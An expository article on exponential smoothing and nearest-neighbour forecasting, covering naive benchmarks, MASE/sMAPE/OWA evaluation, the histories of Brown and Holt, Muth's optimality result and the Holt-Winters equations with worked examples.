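# Exponential smoothing and nearest-neighbour methods in time-series forecasting

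## Forecasting a series from its past

Exponential smoothing and nearest-neighbour forecasting predict the next values of a time series, which is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales. Both methods go back to work in the 1940s and 1950s, and forecasters still use them. Both average past values but weight them differently. Exponential smoothing gives the most weight to the most recent values. Nearest-neighbour forecasting finds past stretches of the series that resemble the latest one and averages the values that followed them.

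### What a series contains

Forecasters usually think of a series as having a level, a trend, a seasonal pattern and noise. The level is the centre of the series, and the textbook chapter *Time series components* describes it as what would remain without the other three. Hyndman's *Forecasting in R* describes a trend as a long-term increase or decrease and a seasonal pattern as one that follows the calendar, by quarter, month or day of the week. Noise is the irregular remainder. An ice-cream shop might sell about 500 tubs in an ordinary month, gain five tubs a month as the town grows, sell 200 extra every July, and still sell 30 tubs more or fewer than those patterns would suggest.

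Hyndman distinguishes seasons from cycles, which are rises and falls of no fixed length. A forecaster can copy forward a pattern that repeats every twelve months, but a business cycle has no fixed interval at which to copy it.

Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, point out that neither trend nor seasonality has a precise formal definition. In practice each is a smoothed version of the data, so two analysts can divide the same series differently without either being wrong. Real series also have structural breaks, sudden changes that often shift the level, which smooth components describe poorly.

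Many organisations need forecasts for a collection of series (a panel), such as the sales of every product in a shop. A forecaster can fit a separate model to each series (a local model) or one model to all of them (a global model).

### Origin, horizon and the naive forecasts

The forecast origin is the last period for which the forecaster has data, and the horizon is the number of periods ahead. A forecast for March from data ending in December has December as its origin and a horizon of three months. If the origin is period $T$, the forecast $h$ periods ahead is usually written $\hat{y}_{T+h}$, and $y_{T+h}$ is the value that later occurs. Short-term fluctuations may dominate one step ahead, but Hewamalage and colleagues note that they may be irrelevant 400 steps ahead, where trend and season may matter most.

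The simplest forecast repeats the last value:

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_T$$

This is the naive forecast. On a strongly seasonal series it does badly, since it always trails behind the season, and the average of the whole history does no better, being too low in the high season and too high in the low one. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* recommends the seasonal naive forecast for such data. It repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, so that next July's forecast is last July's figure. With $m$ periods in a cycle, and for horizons up to one cycle, the formula is

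$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = y_{T+h-m}$$

Neither forecast involves any estimation, which makes them good yardsticks, and they can be hard to beat. If a series is a random walk, meaning that each value equals the previous one plus a random step with an average of zero, the naive forecast is the best one possible, and any method that appears to do better has done so by chance. Hewamalage and colleagues list stock prices, wind speed and wind power among the series that come close to this. They also warn against judging forecasts by eye. From a single origin the naive forecast is a flat line, which practitioners may take for a fault in the model. If the forecaster updates it every period, it becomes a copy of the series shifted one step to the right. This looks like an excellent fit on a chart because readers notice the small horizontal gap between the lines rather than the vertical gap, which is the error.

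### Weights by age and weights by resemblance

Exponential smoothing, in its basic form, and nearest-neighbour forecasting share one formula. The forecast is a weighted average of past values,

$$\hat{y}_{T+1} = w_1 y_1 + w_2 y_2 + \dots + w_T y_T$$

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Everything turns on how the forecaster chooses them.

For a series with past values 10, 12, 11 and 15, the naive forecast puts all the weight on the last value and gives 15, while the plain average weights all four equally and gives 12. Nau, in *Notes on forecasting with moving averages*, treats these as the two ends of a spectrum, with the moving average, the mean of the last few values, in between. A moving average of the last two values gives 13. Its weights drop abruptly from a half to zero, whereas exponential smoothing reduces them gradually, giving each value a constant fraction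 of the weight on the next newer one. If the fraction is one half, the weights from newest to oldest are 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and the forecast is 13.2.

Nearest-neighbour forecasting does not weight past values by their age. In the example, the latest value is 15 and the closest earlier value is 12, which was followed by 11. With one neighbour, all the weight falls on 11, so the forecast is 11.

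A single value describes the present poorly, so in practice forecasters match stretches of several periods. In *Time Series Forecasting with KNN in R*, Martínez, Frías and colleagues forecast the temperature in Nottingham for January 1931 by comparing the twelve months of 1930 with every earlier run of twelve months. The two closest runs were followed by temperatures of 34.8 and 40.0 degrees Fahrenheit, and the forecast was their average, 37.4. Both runs went from January to December, so both outcomes were January temperatures, even though the program had no information about the calendar. This forecast weighted the two neighbours equally, but Martínez and colleagues also offer a version that gives closer neighbours more weight, in proportion to one over the squared distance.

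Weighting past values by age suits a series whose level drifts, because old values mislead, while weighting them by resemblance suits one whose patterns recur, because a stretch from ten years ago may be more informative than last month. A forecaster seldom knows beforehand which description fits, and a series can fit both. Unlike weighting by age, weighting by resemblance can also use past values from other series in a panel.

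Both methods forecast with an average whose weights are non-negative, so their forecasts can never fall outside the range of the values averaged. In the example above, no choice of weights gives a forecast above 15 or below 10. On a rising series, both methods will lag behind unless the forecaster adds a trend explicitly or averages the changes in the series instead of its values.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models predict a series as a weighted sum of its recent values and recent forecast errors. The series is usually differenced first, which means replacing each value with its change from an earlier one. Automatic versions use statistical tests to choose how many times to difference the series, and they choose the number of past values and errors using a criterion that weighs closeness of fit against the number of terms. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory,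 2026) compares one such version with newer methods.

### Testing on data the model has not seen

A model can fit the past values of a series closely and still forecast badly. Forecasters therefore hold back the last part of the series, fit the model to the rest and compare its forecasts with the held-back values.

Martínez and colleagues held back the last six months of a series of monthly deaths from lung disease in Britain and forecast them by averaging two nearest neighbours. The forecasts for the first four months missed by between 9.5 and 75 deaths. For the last month, the mild December of 1979, the forecast was 2,392 deaths and the actual number was 1,915. The mean absolute error was 137.7 deaths over the six months, or 69.8 without December.

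Svetunkov (2025) notes in *Rolling Origin* that when models are tested from a single, fixed origin, an outlier or a shift in level can make a poor model look better than a more suitable one. The usual remedy is to move the origin forward one period at a time and make new forecasts from each origin. With six months of data held back, this yields six forecasts one step ahead, five forecasts two steps ahead, and so on down to one forecast six steps ahead, 21 in all. Hewamalage and colleagues give two reasons for doing this, both from the forecasting researcher Leonard Tashman. A test should include enough forecasts at each horizon to judge by, and its result should not depend on one phase of business, such as the Christmas season.

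A rolling origin helps little if the origins span too short a period. In the lung-disease example, the forecast for December was 2,392 from all six origins, so the same error entered the results six times. A fair test of monthly data needs origins spread over much more than half a year.

As the forecast origin advances, the forecaster can let the training data grow or keep their length fixed by dropping the oldest values. The choice hardly affects exponential smoothing, which gives old values almost no weight. It affects nearest-neighbour forecasting more, because dropping old values removes possible neighbours.

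A test also loses its meaning if information from the held-back period gets into the training data, which statisticians call data leakage. This can happen unnoticed when an analyst smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it. It can also happen, less obviously, in a panel whose series end at different dates, because the history of one series may contain a shock, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, that lies in the test period of another. Any method that learns across series could exploit that, and a nearest-neighbour search across series would do so directly. Hewamalage and colleagues observe that this can easily happen with the data of M4, a 2018 forecasting competition with 100,000 series, because its series are not aligned in time. They also consider a fixed origin possibly sufficient there, since the lack of alignment means that the test periods do not all fall in the same phase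 of the business cycle.

### MASE, sMAPE and OWA

The mean absolute error is in the units of the series. It works well enough for one series, but in an average over a panel, products that sell by the thousand would outweigh those that sell by the dozen. Forecasters therefore use measures without units for panels.

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error, or sMAPE, divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. Over a horizon of $H$ periods,

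$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100\%}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{2\,|y_{T+h}-\hat{y}_{T+h}|}{|y_{T+h}|+|\hat{y}_{T+h}|}$$

The symmetric mean absolute percentage error does not treat errors in both directions equally. Häußer (2026), in *Echo State Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, describes it as doing so, but Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) cite work showing otherwise. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 110 scores 9.5% and a forecast of 90 scores 10.5%. Zeros are a worse problem, because when the outcome is zero, every nonzero forecast scores 200%, however close it was. The M4 organisers avoided this by leaving out series with many zeros and adding a constant to series with very low values, so that their minimum became 10. That kept the percentages finite but made them depend on the constant.

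Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, to get round such problems. They tried the older measures on three ordinary series, among them the monthly returns of Disney shares and the sales of a lubricant, and kept running into infinite or undefined values. Only MASE was usable on all three. It divides the mean absolute error of the forecasts by $Q$, the mean absolute error that the naive forecast, one step ahead, would have made over the history:

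$$Q = \frac{|y_{m+1}-y_1|+|y_{m+2}-y_2|+\dots+|y_T-y_{T-m}|}{T-m}, \qquad \text{MASE} = \frac{1}{HQ}\sum_{h=1}^{H}|\hat{y}_{T+h}-y_{T+h}|$$

For a series without seasons $m$ is 1. For monthly data it is usually 12, and the yardstick is then the seasonal naive forecast.

Suppose a series has the history 10, 12, 11, 15. The absolute changes from one value to the next are 2, 1 and 4, so the naive error is their mean, 7/3, or 2.33. If the forecast is 13 for each of the next two periods and the outcomes are 14 and 16, the absolute errors are 1 and 3, with a mean of 2. The MASE is then 2/2.33 = 0.86.

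A MASE below 1 means only that the forecast's errors were smaller on average than the naive errors over the history, which may have been harder to forecast. Häußer explains it as a win over the naive forecast, but the example shows that it need not be one. The naive forecast from the same origin is 15 for both periods. It misses by 1 each time, so its MASE is 0.43, lower than the 0.86 of the forecast being tested. It is also common for a respectable forecast over many periods to have a MASE above 1, because errors tend to grow with the horizon and the denominator uses only errors one step or one season ahead.

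The denominator can also be unreliable when the history is short. With two years of monthly data, it is based on only twelve differences. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated two kinds of seasonal series and found that, at that length, the denominator varied from series to series by a third of its average or more. With 200 months, the variation fell to 9% for one kind, but for the other it was between 34% and 44% at every length they tried, so a longer history does not always help. If the history never changes, the denominator is zero and MASE is undefined.

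The M4 organisers ranked forecasts by the overall weighted average, or OWA, which combines the two measures and compares them with a benchmark called Naive2. Naive2 is the naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment: if a statistical test detects a season, the program removes it, repeats the last adjusted value and puts the season back. OWA is

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

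where each term is first averaged over all the series. Naive2 itself scores exactly 1, and lower is better. On the M4 data Naive2 had a MASE of 1.91 and an sMAPE of 13.56%. A method with 1.63 and 12.65%, in an illustration from *Topological Attention for Time Series Forecasting* (2021), has ratios of 0.85 and 0.93 and so an OWA of 0.89, or about 11% better than the benchmark.

OWA reveals the failure that MASE did not show in the small example, because its benchmark forecasts the same periods as the method being tested. The example has no seasonality to remove, so Naive2 is the plain naive forecast of 15. The forecast of 13 has an sMAPE of 14.0%, compared with 6.7% for Naive2, and twice the MASE, so its OWA is about 2.05.

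OWA is calculated from means over the whole panel, so a few very bad forecasts can shift it. Häußer ran one method on 2,400 monthly series thirty times, each with a different random starting point. In one run, a MASE of 60.4 on a single series raised the mean to 0.907, while the means of the other runs were between 0.878 and 0.894. The median for that run, 0.717, was in line with the rest.

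## Simple exponential smoothing

Robert G. Brown developed exponential smoothing as an operations research analyst for the US Navy during the Second World War. In 1944 the Navy assigned him to build a model for tracking submarines from information on their location. Gardner (2006) reports in *Exponential smoothing* that a mechanical computing device, the ball-disk integrator, used this information to estimate a submarine's velocity and how far ahead of it a destroyer should aim its depth charges. Brown's model was essentially simple exponential smoothing, the version without trend or season, applied to continuous measurements.

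In the early 1950s Brown adapted the method to data recorded at regular intervals and used it to forecast the demand for spare parts in Navy inventory systems. He presented this work at a 1956 conference of the Operations Research Society of America, and the talk became the basis of his first book, *Statistical Forecasting for Inventory Control* (1959). The term "exponential smoothing" seems to date from Brown's writing of that year, according to *Some Remarks on Exponential Smoothing* (Zehna, 1966). Charles Holt independently developed a similar method in the 1950s.

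The Navy adopted the method throughout its inventory systems during the 1950s because it needed less data storage. Updating a twelve-month moving average means adding the newest month and dropping the oldest, so a computer must keep all twelve months on file for every item. Exponential smoothing needs only the previous average and the new value. For an inventory of 50,000 items, roughly the size of a Navy distribution system that Gardner studied, this reduces the number of stored figures from 600,000 to 50,000.

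Accuracy was a weaker argument for the change. In *An Empirical Test of Exponential Smoothing*, written for the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, Astrachan and Sherbrooke (1964) compared the method with the Air Force's own procedure. That procedure was a plain average of past demand, which for the B-52 bomber meant demand per hour flown. They used data on recoverable B-52 parts, Falcon missile components and cheap B-52 parts issued from a depot. Exponential smoothing was not significantly better on any of the three sets, though Astrachan and Sherbrooke still thought its computational advantages worth having.

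### Updating the level

The forecaster keeps one number for each series, the level $\ell$, and revises it whenever a new value arrives. The new level is a weighted average of the new value and the old level:

$$\ell_t = \alpha y_t + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{t-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smoothing parameter, a number between 0 and 1. Brown and Holt both used this recurrence form. The same equation, rearranged, gives the error-correction form:

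$$\ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha\,(y_t - \ell_{t-1})$$

The old level was the forecast for period $t$, so the bracket is the forecast error, and the forecaster moves the level by a fraction $\alpha$ of that error. Brown and Meyer (1961), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Exponential Smoothing*, described the method as a formal version of the familiar process of learning.

Take the series 10, 12, 11, 15 from the previous section, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and a starting level of 10.

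| Value | Level before | Error | Level after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 2 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| 15 | 11 | 4 | 13 |

The last level, 13, is the forecast for every future period, $\hat{y}_{T+h} = \ell_T$, because the method has no trend or seasonal component.

Replacing $\ell_{t-1}$ in the recurrence with its own formula, and repeating this back to the start of the series, gives

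$$\ell_T = \alpha y_T + \alpha(1-\alpha)\,y_{T-1} + \alpha(1-\alpha)^2 y_{T-2} + \dots + \alpha(1-\alpha)^{T-1} y_1 + (1-\alpha)^T \ell_0$$

Each weight is therefore $1-\alpha$ times the weight on the next more recent observation, and the remaining weight goes to the starting level $\ell_0$. In the example, the weights are 1/2 on 15, 1/4 on 11, 1/8 on 12, 1/16 on 10 and 1/16 on the starting level, and the weighted sum is 13.

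The result of 13.2 in the previous section came from the same series and the same fraction of one half, but with no starting level and with the four weights scaled up to add to 1. Zehna and Bessler proposed this variant, which they called finite exponential smoothing, for an inventory problem in which the ordinary weights added to less than 1.

### Choosing the smoothing parameter

A large $\alpha$ lets the level follow real changes quickly, but it also lets the level chase chance fluctuations. With $\alpha = 1$ the method is the naive forecast, and with $\alpha$ close to 0 the level hardly moves from where it started. A forecaster who uses a moving average faces the same choice when deciding how many periods to include, and Astrachan and Sherbrooke used this to translate one method into the other. In a moving average of $N$ periods the data have an average age of $(N-1)/2$ periods, counting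 the newest as 0. In exponential smoothing with a long history, the average age is $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. The two are equal when

$$\alpha = \frac{2}{N+1}$$

so a nine-month moving average corresponds to $\alpha = 0.2$ and a nineteen-month one to $\alpha = 0.1$. If the observations are independent draws from one population, the two forecasts also have the same variance. They still differ in detail, since with $\alpha = 0.2$ about 13% of the weight falls on values more than nine months old, which the moving average ignores.

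In the 1960s users often chose $\alpha$ by habit. Astrachan and Sherbrooke chose 0.10 and 0.20 after a trial run, and noted that the Navy and several industrial firms used similar values. Gardner wrote in 2006 that there was no longer any excuse for arbitrary parameters, because a spreadsheet can search for the best value. The search usually picks the $\alpha$ that minimizes the sum of squared one-step forecast errors over the history.

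In the four-value example, with a starting level of 10, the sum of squared errors is 30 for $\alpha = 0$, 20 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and 21 for $\alpha = 1$. The minimum is 19.2, near $\alpha = 0.7$, which gives a forecast of 13.8. The sum barely changes between $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$, while the forecast rises from 13 to 15, so four values are too few to estimate $\alpha$ reliably. Gardner warns that the sum of squares can have several local minima and suggests starting the search from more than one point.

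It is less clear how often to refit the parameters as new data arrive. Fildes and others compared three policies on 261 telecommunications series, using simple smoothing and two versions with trend: arbitrary parameters, parameters fitted once, and parameters refitted at every forecast origin. Refitting every time was the most accurate. Gardner, who reports the test, doubts that it is conclusive for less well-behaved series.

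### The starting level

The first observation has no previous level to update, so the forecaster has to supply an initial level. After $T$ periods, the weight on this initial level shrinks to $(1-\alpha)^T$. After a year of monthly data, the weight is negligible with $\alpha = 0.5$ but still 28% with $\alpha = 0.1$.

Zehna criticised Brown for neglecting the choice of starting value. Brown's early papers and his 1963 textbook implied different starting values, and most of the textbook's results held only for very long histories, which Brown seldom made clear. The starting value matters for a new item in a store. If the manager starts the item's level at zero because there has been no demand yet, and demand then runs at a steady 10 a month, the level after twelve months with $\alpha = 0.1$ is only 7.2.

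Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, tested how much the starting level affects accuracy in practice. They used the 1,001 series of the M-competition, a forecasting contest of 1982 and a forerunner of M4. For simple smoothing they tried five starting levels:

- the mean of the history;
- the first value;
- zero;
- a level estimated from the first third of the history;
- the level reached by running the method backwards from the newest value to the oldest.

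They combined each of these with five loss functions, which measure the error that the program minimises when it fits $\alpha$. The five were the mean absolute, squared and cubed errors, and the mean and median absolute percentage errors. The forecasts ran six years, eight quarters or eighteen months ahead, depending on the series.

Across all 25 combinations, the mean absolute percentage error of the forecasts stayed between 16.7% and 17.1%. Even starting from zero did no noticeable harm. Makridakis and Hibon also tried penalising errors in one direction more than in the other, which for simple smoothing mostly changed the result in the second decimal place. Because an average over a thousand series could hide large differences that cancel out, they also checked the individual differences, and the great majority were below 1%. On the 261 telecommunications series, the error of simple smoothing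 was again almost the same, at about 18%, whatever the starting level and loss function.

Gardner's explanation, which Makridakis and Hibon quote from private correspondence, is that the fitted smoothing parameter compensates for the starting level. A bad start produces large early errors, so the fitted $\alpha$ is larger to move the level away from the start faster. The four-value example is an extreme case. Starting from 0 instead of 10, the best $\alpha$ is 1 and the forecast is 15 instead of 13.8. The compensation distorts the forecast because the first error dominates such a short history.

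Makridakis and Hibon limit their conclusion to automatic forecasting of many series, and allow that an analyst working on one series might still gain from choosing carefully. Gardner makes a similar exception for series with outliers, where he prefers to minimise the mean absolute error because squaring gives one extreme value a lot of influence. He still advises trying both criteria. Newer software often estimates the starting level together with $\alpha$ by maximum likelihood, instead of choosing it separately.

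### Muth's random walk with noise

Brown justified the geometric weights by their convenience and intuitive appeal. In 1956 the economist Milton Friedman was equally informal when he proposed that consumers forecast their income with such weights, a scheme economists call adaptive expectations. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* explains that in 1960 John Muth started with this forecasting method and looked for a kind of series on which it would be the best one.

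His answer was a random walk observed with noise. The true level $\mu_t$ follows the random walk, and the forecaster sees it only through a disturbance that lasts one period:

$$\mu_t = \mu_{t-1} + \eta_t, \qquad y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The steps $\eta_t$ and the noise $\varepsilon_t$ are independent and average zero. Monthly sales might behave like this if some customers start or stop buying permanently while others buy early or late. Because future steps average zero, the best forecast for every later month is the best estimate of the present level, so the forecast is a flat line.

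The best $\alpha$ depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio $q$, the variance of the steps divided by the variance of the noise. To see why, set the noise variance to 1 and let $V$ be the long-run variance of the gap between the true level and the forecaster's estimate. Each update shrinks the old gap by the factor $1-\alpha$ and lets in a fraction $\alpha$ of the new noise, after which the level takes another step. So

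$$V = (1-\alpha)^2 V + \alpha^2 + q$$

The next value also contains fresh noise with a variance of 1, so the mean squared error of the one-step forecast is

$$V + 1 = \frac{q + 2\alpha}{\alpha(2-\alpha)}$$

This is smallest when $\alpha^2 + q\alpha - q = 0$, and the positive solution is

$$\alpha = \frac{-q + \sqrt{q^2 + 4q}}{2}$$

*Exponentially weighted estimands and the exponential family* (2025) gives the same formula, derived from the Kalman filter, which updates its estimate of a hidden quantity with each noisy measurement. When the steps and the noise have equal variances, $q$ is 1 and the best $\alpha$ is 0.618. In QuantEcon's numerical example, the standard deviation of the noise is five times that of the steps, so $q$ is 0.04 and the best $\alpha$ is 0.181. As $q$ grows, $\alpha$ approaches 1 and the forecast approaches the naive forecast.

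The error formula also helps explain why an imperfect $\alpha$ often increases the error only slightly. With $q = 1$, using $\alpha = 0.5$ instead of the optimal 0.618 raises the mean squared error by only 2%. Using 1, which gives the naive forecast, raises it by 15%, and using 0.2 raises it by 49%.

This calculation finds the best $\alpha$ but doesn't show whether some other pattern of weights would do better. Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, answers this using the changes in the series from one period to the next. Each change is a step plus the new noise minus the old noise. Neighbouring changes share one noise term with opposite signs, so their correlation is $-1/(q+2)$, while changes further apart are uncorrelated. The series therefore follows an ARIMA model with one round of differencing and one past error, and Pollock shows that the best forecast for this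 model has exactly the geometric weights of exponential smoothing. A forecaster can check the data for this pattern, since with $q = 1$ the correlation between neighbouring changes should be about $-1/3$.

Brown advised choosing $1-\alpha$ between 0.7 and 0.9, which puts $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3. By Muth's formula, that range is optimal only if the variance of the steps is between about 1% and 13% of the variance of the noise. Ledolter and Box (1976), in *Conditions for the Optimality of Exponential Smoothing Forecast Procedures*, found neither empirical nor theoretical support for Brown's range. Their main example was the daily closing price of IBM shares, which Brown had forecast using a form of smoothing that fits a quadratic curve, with a discount factor of 0.9. Ledolter and Box let the data determine the model and got one very close to a random walk, which corresponds to an $\alpha$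 near 1. Their model's one-day-ahead forecasts had a mean squared error of 92, compared with 187 for Brown's.

They also saw no reason why real series should follow the particular processes for which smoothing is optimal. The objection is fair, but Gardner cites several studies in which simple smoothing did well on other kinds of series. He also describes a simulation in which Hyndman generated series from the ARIMA model that underlies simple smoothing, then had a program choose among several ARIMA models by a standard criterion. The program often chose wrongly, and its forecasts had significantly larger squared errors than those from simple smoothing.

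### Letting the parameter change

Muth's calculation assumes a long history. With a short one, the best $\alpha$ changes with each new value even if the process stays the same. If the forecaster knows nothing beforehand, the first value should set the level entirely, so $\alpha = 1$. For $q = 0.04$, the Kalman filter gives an $\alpha$ of 0.51 at the second value, 0.35 at the third and 0.19 at the tenth, approaching 0.181. Convergence is slower when $q$ is smaller. Ralph Snyder built a method on this idea in 1988 and tested it on 111 of the M-competition series. Gardner reports that it was slightly more accurate than ordinary simple smoothing on annual and quarterly data and about the same on monthly data.

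Adaptive smoothing usually means changing $\alpha$ when the series seems to change. This is difficult because a large error can come from either a shift in the level or an outlier. The forecaster should raise $\alpha$ after a shift, to follow the new level, but lower it after an outlier, to ignore that value. In 1985 Gardner reviewed the many schemes for this and found no credible evidence for any of them.

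Later attempts had mixed results. Pantazopoulos and Pappis proposed in 1996 to set $\alpha$ to the size of the two-step error divided by the size of the one-step error. This ratio very often exceeds 1 and is then reset to 1, which produces the naive forecast. Flores, Olson and Pearce compared fixed and adaptive parameters on 967 demand series from a distributor of electronic components, measuring the cost of excess stock and lost sales. For items with profit margins above 10%, simple smoothing with a fixed parameter was the cheapest method. Mentzer and Gomes used a version of smoothing with trend and season, setting the level parameter equal to the latest absolute percentage error. They reported the best results of any method on the M-competition data. When James Taylor applied their rule to data from M3, a later competition, it was the worst smoothing method he tried, and Gardner could find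 no explanation for the contradiction.

Taylor's own method, from 2004, was the only adaptive one that Gardner credited with a significant gain over a fixed parameter. It calculates a new $\alpha$ each period from the latest squared error:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{1}{1+\exp(a + b\,e_t^2)}$$

The formula keeps $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1, and the forecaster estimates $a$ and $b$ from the history of the series. A large error raises $\alpha_t$ if $b$ is negative, which suits a shift in level, and lowers it if $b$ is positive, which suits an outlier. Taylor tested the method on the 1,428 monthly series of M3, forecasting each of the last 18 months one step ahead. It had the lowest mean and median percentage errors of the methods he compared, and the advantage in the mean was statistically significant. The test covered only one-step forecasts. A single value of $b$ also cannot suit a series that has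 both outliers and shifts in level.

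## Adding trend and seasonality

Simple smoothing forecasts a flat line, so it lags behind a series that keeps growing. Suppose sales rise by 2 every month and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Each update moves the level by a fifth of the forecast error, so the level rises by 2 a month only once the error has grown to 10. From then on, every one-month forecast is 10 too low. Simple smoothing also lags behind seasonal changes, as the naive forecast does.

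In April 1957 Charles Holt proposed a solution to both problems in a memorandum for the Office of Naval Research, which was funding a study of production planning at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh. In a history of the project, Klein writes that its test case was a paint factory that regularly stocked about 1,500 items, most with wide seasonal swings in sales. The researchers wanted a forecast for each item that needed little computing. Gardner writes that Holt worked independently of Brown, but Klein reports that the Carnegie team learned of exponential smoothing from Brown's conference talk in 1956 and that Holt visited Brown early in 1957. Gardner and Klein both credit Holt with the seasonal equations.

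The memorandum circulated widely, but the *International Journal of Forecasting* did not publish the full text until 2004, with an introduction titled *Charles Holt's report on exponentially weighted moving averages*. Peter Winters, a graduate student on the project, programmed the method on an IBM 650 computer and published tests of it in 1960. Forecasters have since called it the Holt-Winters method.

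### The three equations

The method keeps a level $\ell$, a trend $b$, which is the expected change in the level per period, and one seasonal index $s$ for each season of the cycle. An index of 1.2 for March means that March sales usually run 20% above the level. With $m$ seasons in a cycle, and for horizons up to one cycle, the forecast is

$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = (\ell_T + h\,b_T)\,s_{T+h-m}$$

For longer horizons the forecaster reuses the same indices. In the tutorial *The Holt-Winters Approach to Exponential Smoothing*, Goodwin (2010) uses the example of an item with a level of 500, a trend of 5 a month and an index of 1.2 for the coming month. The forecast is 505 × 1.2 = 606. Suppose sales turn out to be 630, and the smoothing parameters for level, trend and season are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5.

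The level equation first removes the season from the new value by dividing by last year's index, then averages the result with the level that the forecaster expected:

$$\ell_t = (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}) + \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_{t-m}}$$

Here 630/1.2 is 525, the expected level was 505, and the new level is 509. The trend equation averages the latest change in the level with the old trend:

$$b_t = \beta(\ell_t-\ell_{t-1}) + (1-\beta)\,b_{t-1}$$

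The level rose by 9, so the trend moves from 5 to 5.4. Finally, the seasonal equation averages the ratio of sales to level with last year's index for the same month:

$$s_t = \gamma\,\frac{y_t}{\ell_t} + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}$$

The ratio is 630/509, or 1.238, and the new index is 1.219. The forecaster will not use this index until the same month next year. Fixing every index at 1 removes the seasonal equation and leaves Holt's linear trend method.

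Winters divided by the new level in the seasonal equation. Holt's original version, like some modern textbooks, divided by the expected level, 505, which gives an index of 1.224 instead of 1.219 in the example. Gardner cites Koehler and others, who found that the choice matters little as long as all three parameters are below about 0.3.

### Winters's tests

Winters (1960), in *Forecasting Sales by Exponentially Weighted Moving Averages*, used three sales series: seven years of monthly sales of a cooking utensil, five years of two-monthly sales of one colour and can size of paint, and seven years of monthly counts of cellars dug for prefabricated houses. Winters used the first three years of each series (two for the paint) to set the starting values, then forecast the remaining periods, each one period ahead. The paper compares the method with two simpler ones. One averaged the last two periods,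 and the other multiplied the average of the past year by a seasonal factor. The table shows the standard deviation of the forecast errors.

| Method | Cooking utensil | Paint | Cellars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the last two periods | 733 | 177.9 | 28.6 |
| Past year's average with seasonal factor | 512 | 97.5 | 22.6 |
| Holt-Winters, same parameters for all three | 494 | 85.5 | 22.2 |
| Holt-Winters, best parameters for each | 479 | 83.5 | 19.0 |

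The last row overstates the method's accuracy because Winters chose its parameters by their errors on the same periods the table covers. The parameters in the row above also came from a search over these periods, but a single set was used for all three products. With that set, the advantage over the stronger competing method was 12% for the paint but only 4% for the utensil and 2% for the cellars. Even the best forecasts had errors with a standard deviation of 26% to 38% of average sales.

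Winters also found that the error changed little near the best parameters, so one set could serve a large class of products. Far from the best values, the error could become very large. For the utensil, level, seasonal and trend parameters of 0.2, 0.8 and 1 gave a standard deviation of 20,850. For the cellars, the best seasonal and trend parameters were both zero, so the seasonal and trend estimates from the first three years were used unchanged for the next four. Winters attributed this to a stable pattern, since the cellars were also the easiest series to forecast.

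### Additive and multiplicative seasons

Multiplicative indices suit a series whose seasonal swings grow with its level. If the swings stay the same size, an additive season fits better. It replaces each index with an amount in the units of the series, and the forecaster subtracts and adds where the multiplicative version divides and multiplies:

$$\ell_t = (1-\alpha)(\ell_{t-1}+b_{t-1}) + \alpha(y_t - s_{t-m}), \qquad s_t = \gamma(y_t-\ell_t) + (1-\gamma)\,s_{t-m}$$

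$$\hat{y}_{T+h} = \ell_T + h\,b_T + s_{T+h-m}$$

The trend equation stays the same. At a level of 500, a multiplicative seasonal index of 1.2 and an additive seasonal term of 100 both give a forecast of 600. If the level doubles to 1,000, the multiplicative forecast is 1,200 and the additive forecast is 1,100.

The textbook chapter *Holt-Winters’ seasonal method* fits the additive and multiplicative versions to the number of nights international tourists spent in Australia each quarter from 2005 to 2015. The first-quarter figure rose from 42 million to 73 million, and the gap between the first and second quarters widened from about 18 million to 26 million. The multiplicative indices stayed at about 1.24 for the first quarter and 0.77 for the second, while the additive ones grew in size year after year, from 9.5 million to 12.2 million for the first quarter and from −9.1 million to −13.0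 million for the second. The multiplicative version fitted the history better with the same number of parameters. It forecast 80.1 million nights for the first quarter of 2016, compared with 76.1 million from the additive version.

### Renormalising the seasonal indices

Seasonal indices should only redistribute sales within the year, so additive indices should add up to zero and multiplicative ones should average 1. Winters scaled the twelve starting indices to add up to 12 for this reason. The equations do not preserve the total, because they update only one index each period.

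In a quarterly series with a level of 100, no trend, and additive indices of 20, −10, −20 and 10, the forecast for the first quarter is 120. If the outcome is 130, then with $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$ the level rises to 102 and the first index to 24. The indices now add up to 4, an average of 1 per quarter, which should be part of the level. Each forecast error shifts this average slightly, and the shifts accumulate.

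To renormalise, the forecaster subtracts 1 from each index and adds 1 to the level. The next quarter's forecast is 102 − 10 = 92 before the correction and 103 − 11 = 92 after it. Gardner reports that Lawton found in 1998 that, without renormalisation, the additive method's level and indices are biased, but the two errors cancel in the forecast and the trend is correct. Adjusting only the indices, a common practice, is worse than doing nothing unless the forecaster does it every period. In the example, it would leave the forecasts 1 too low until the level caught up.

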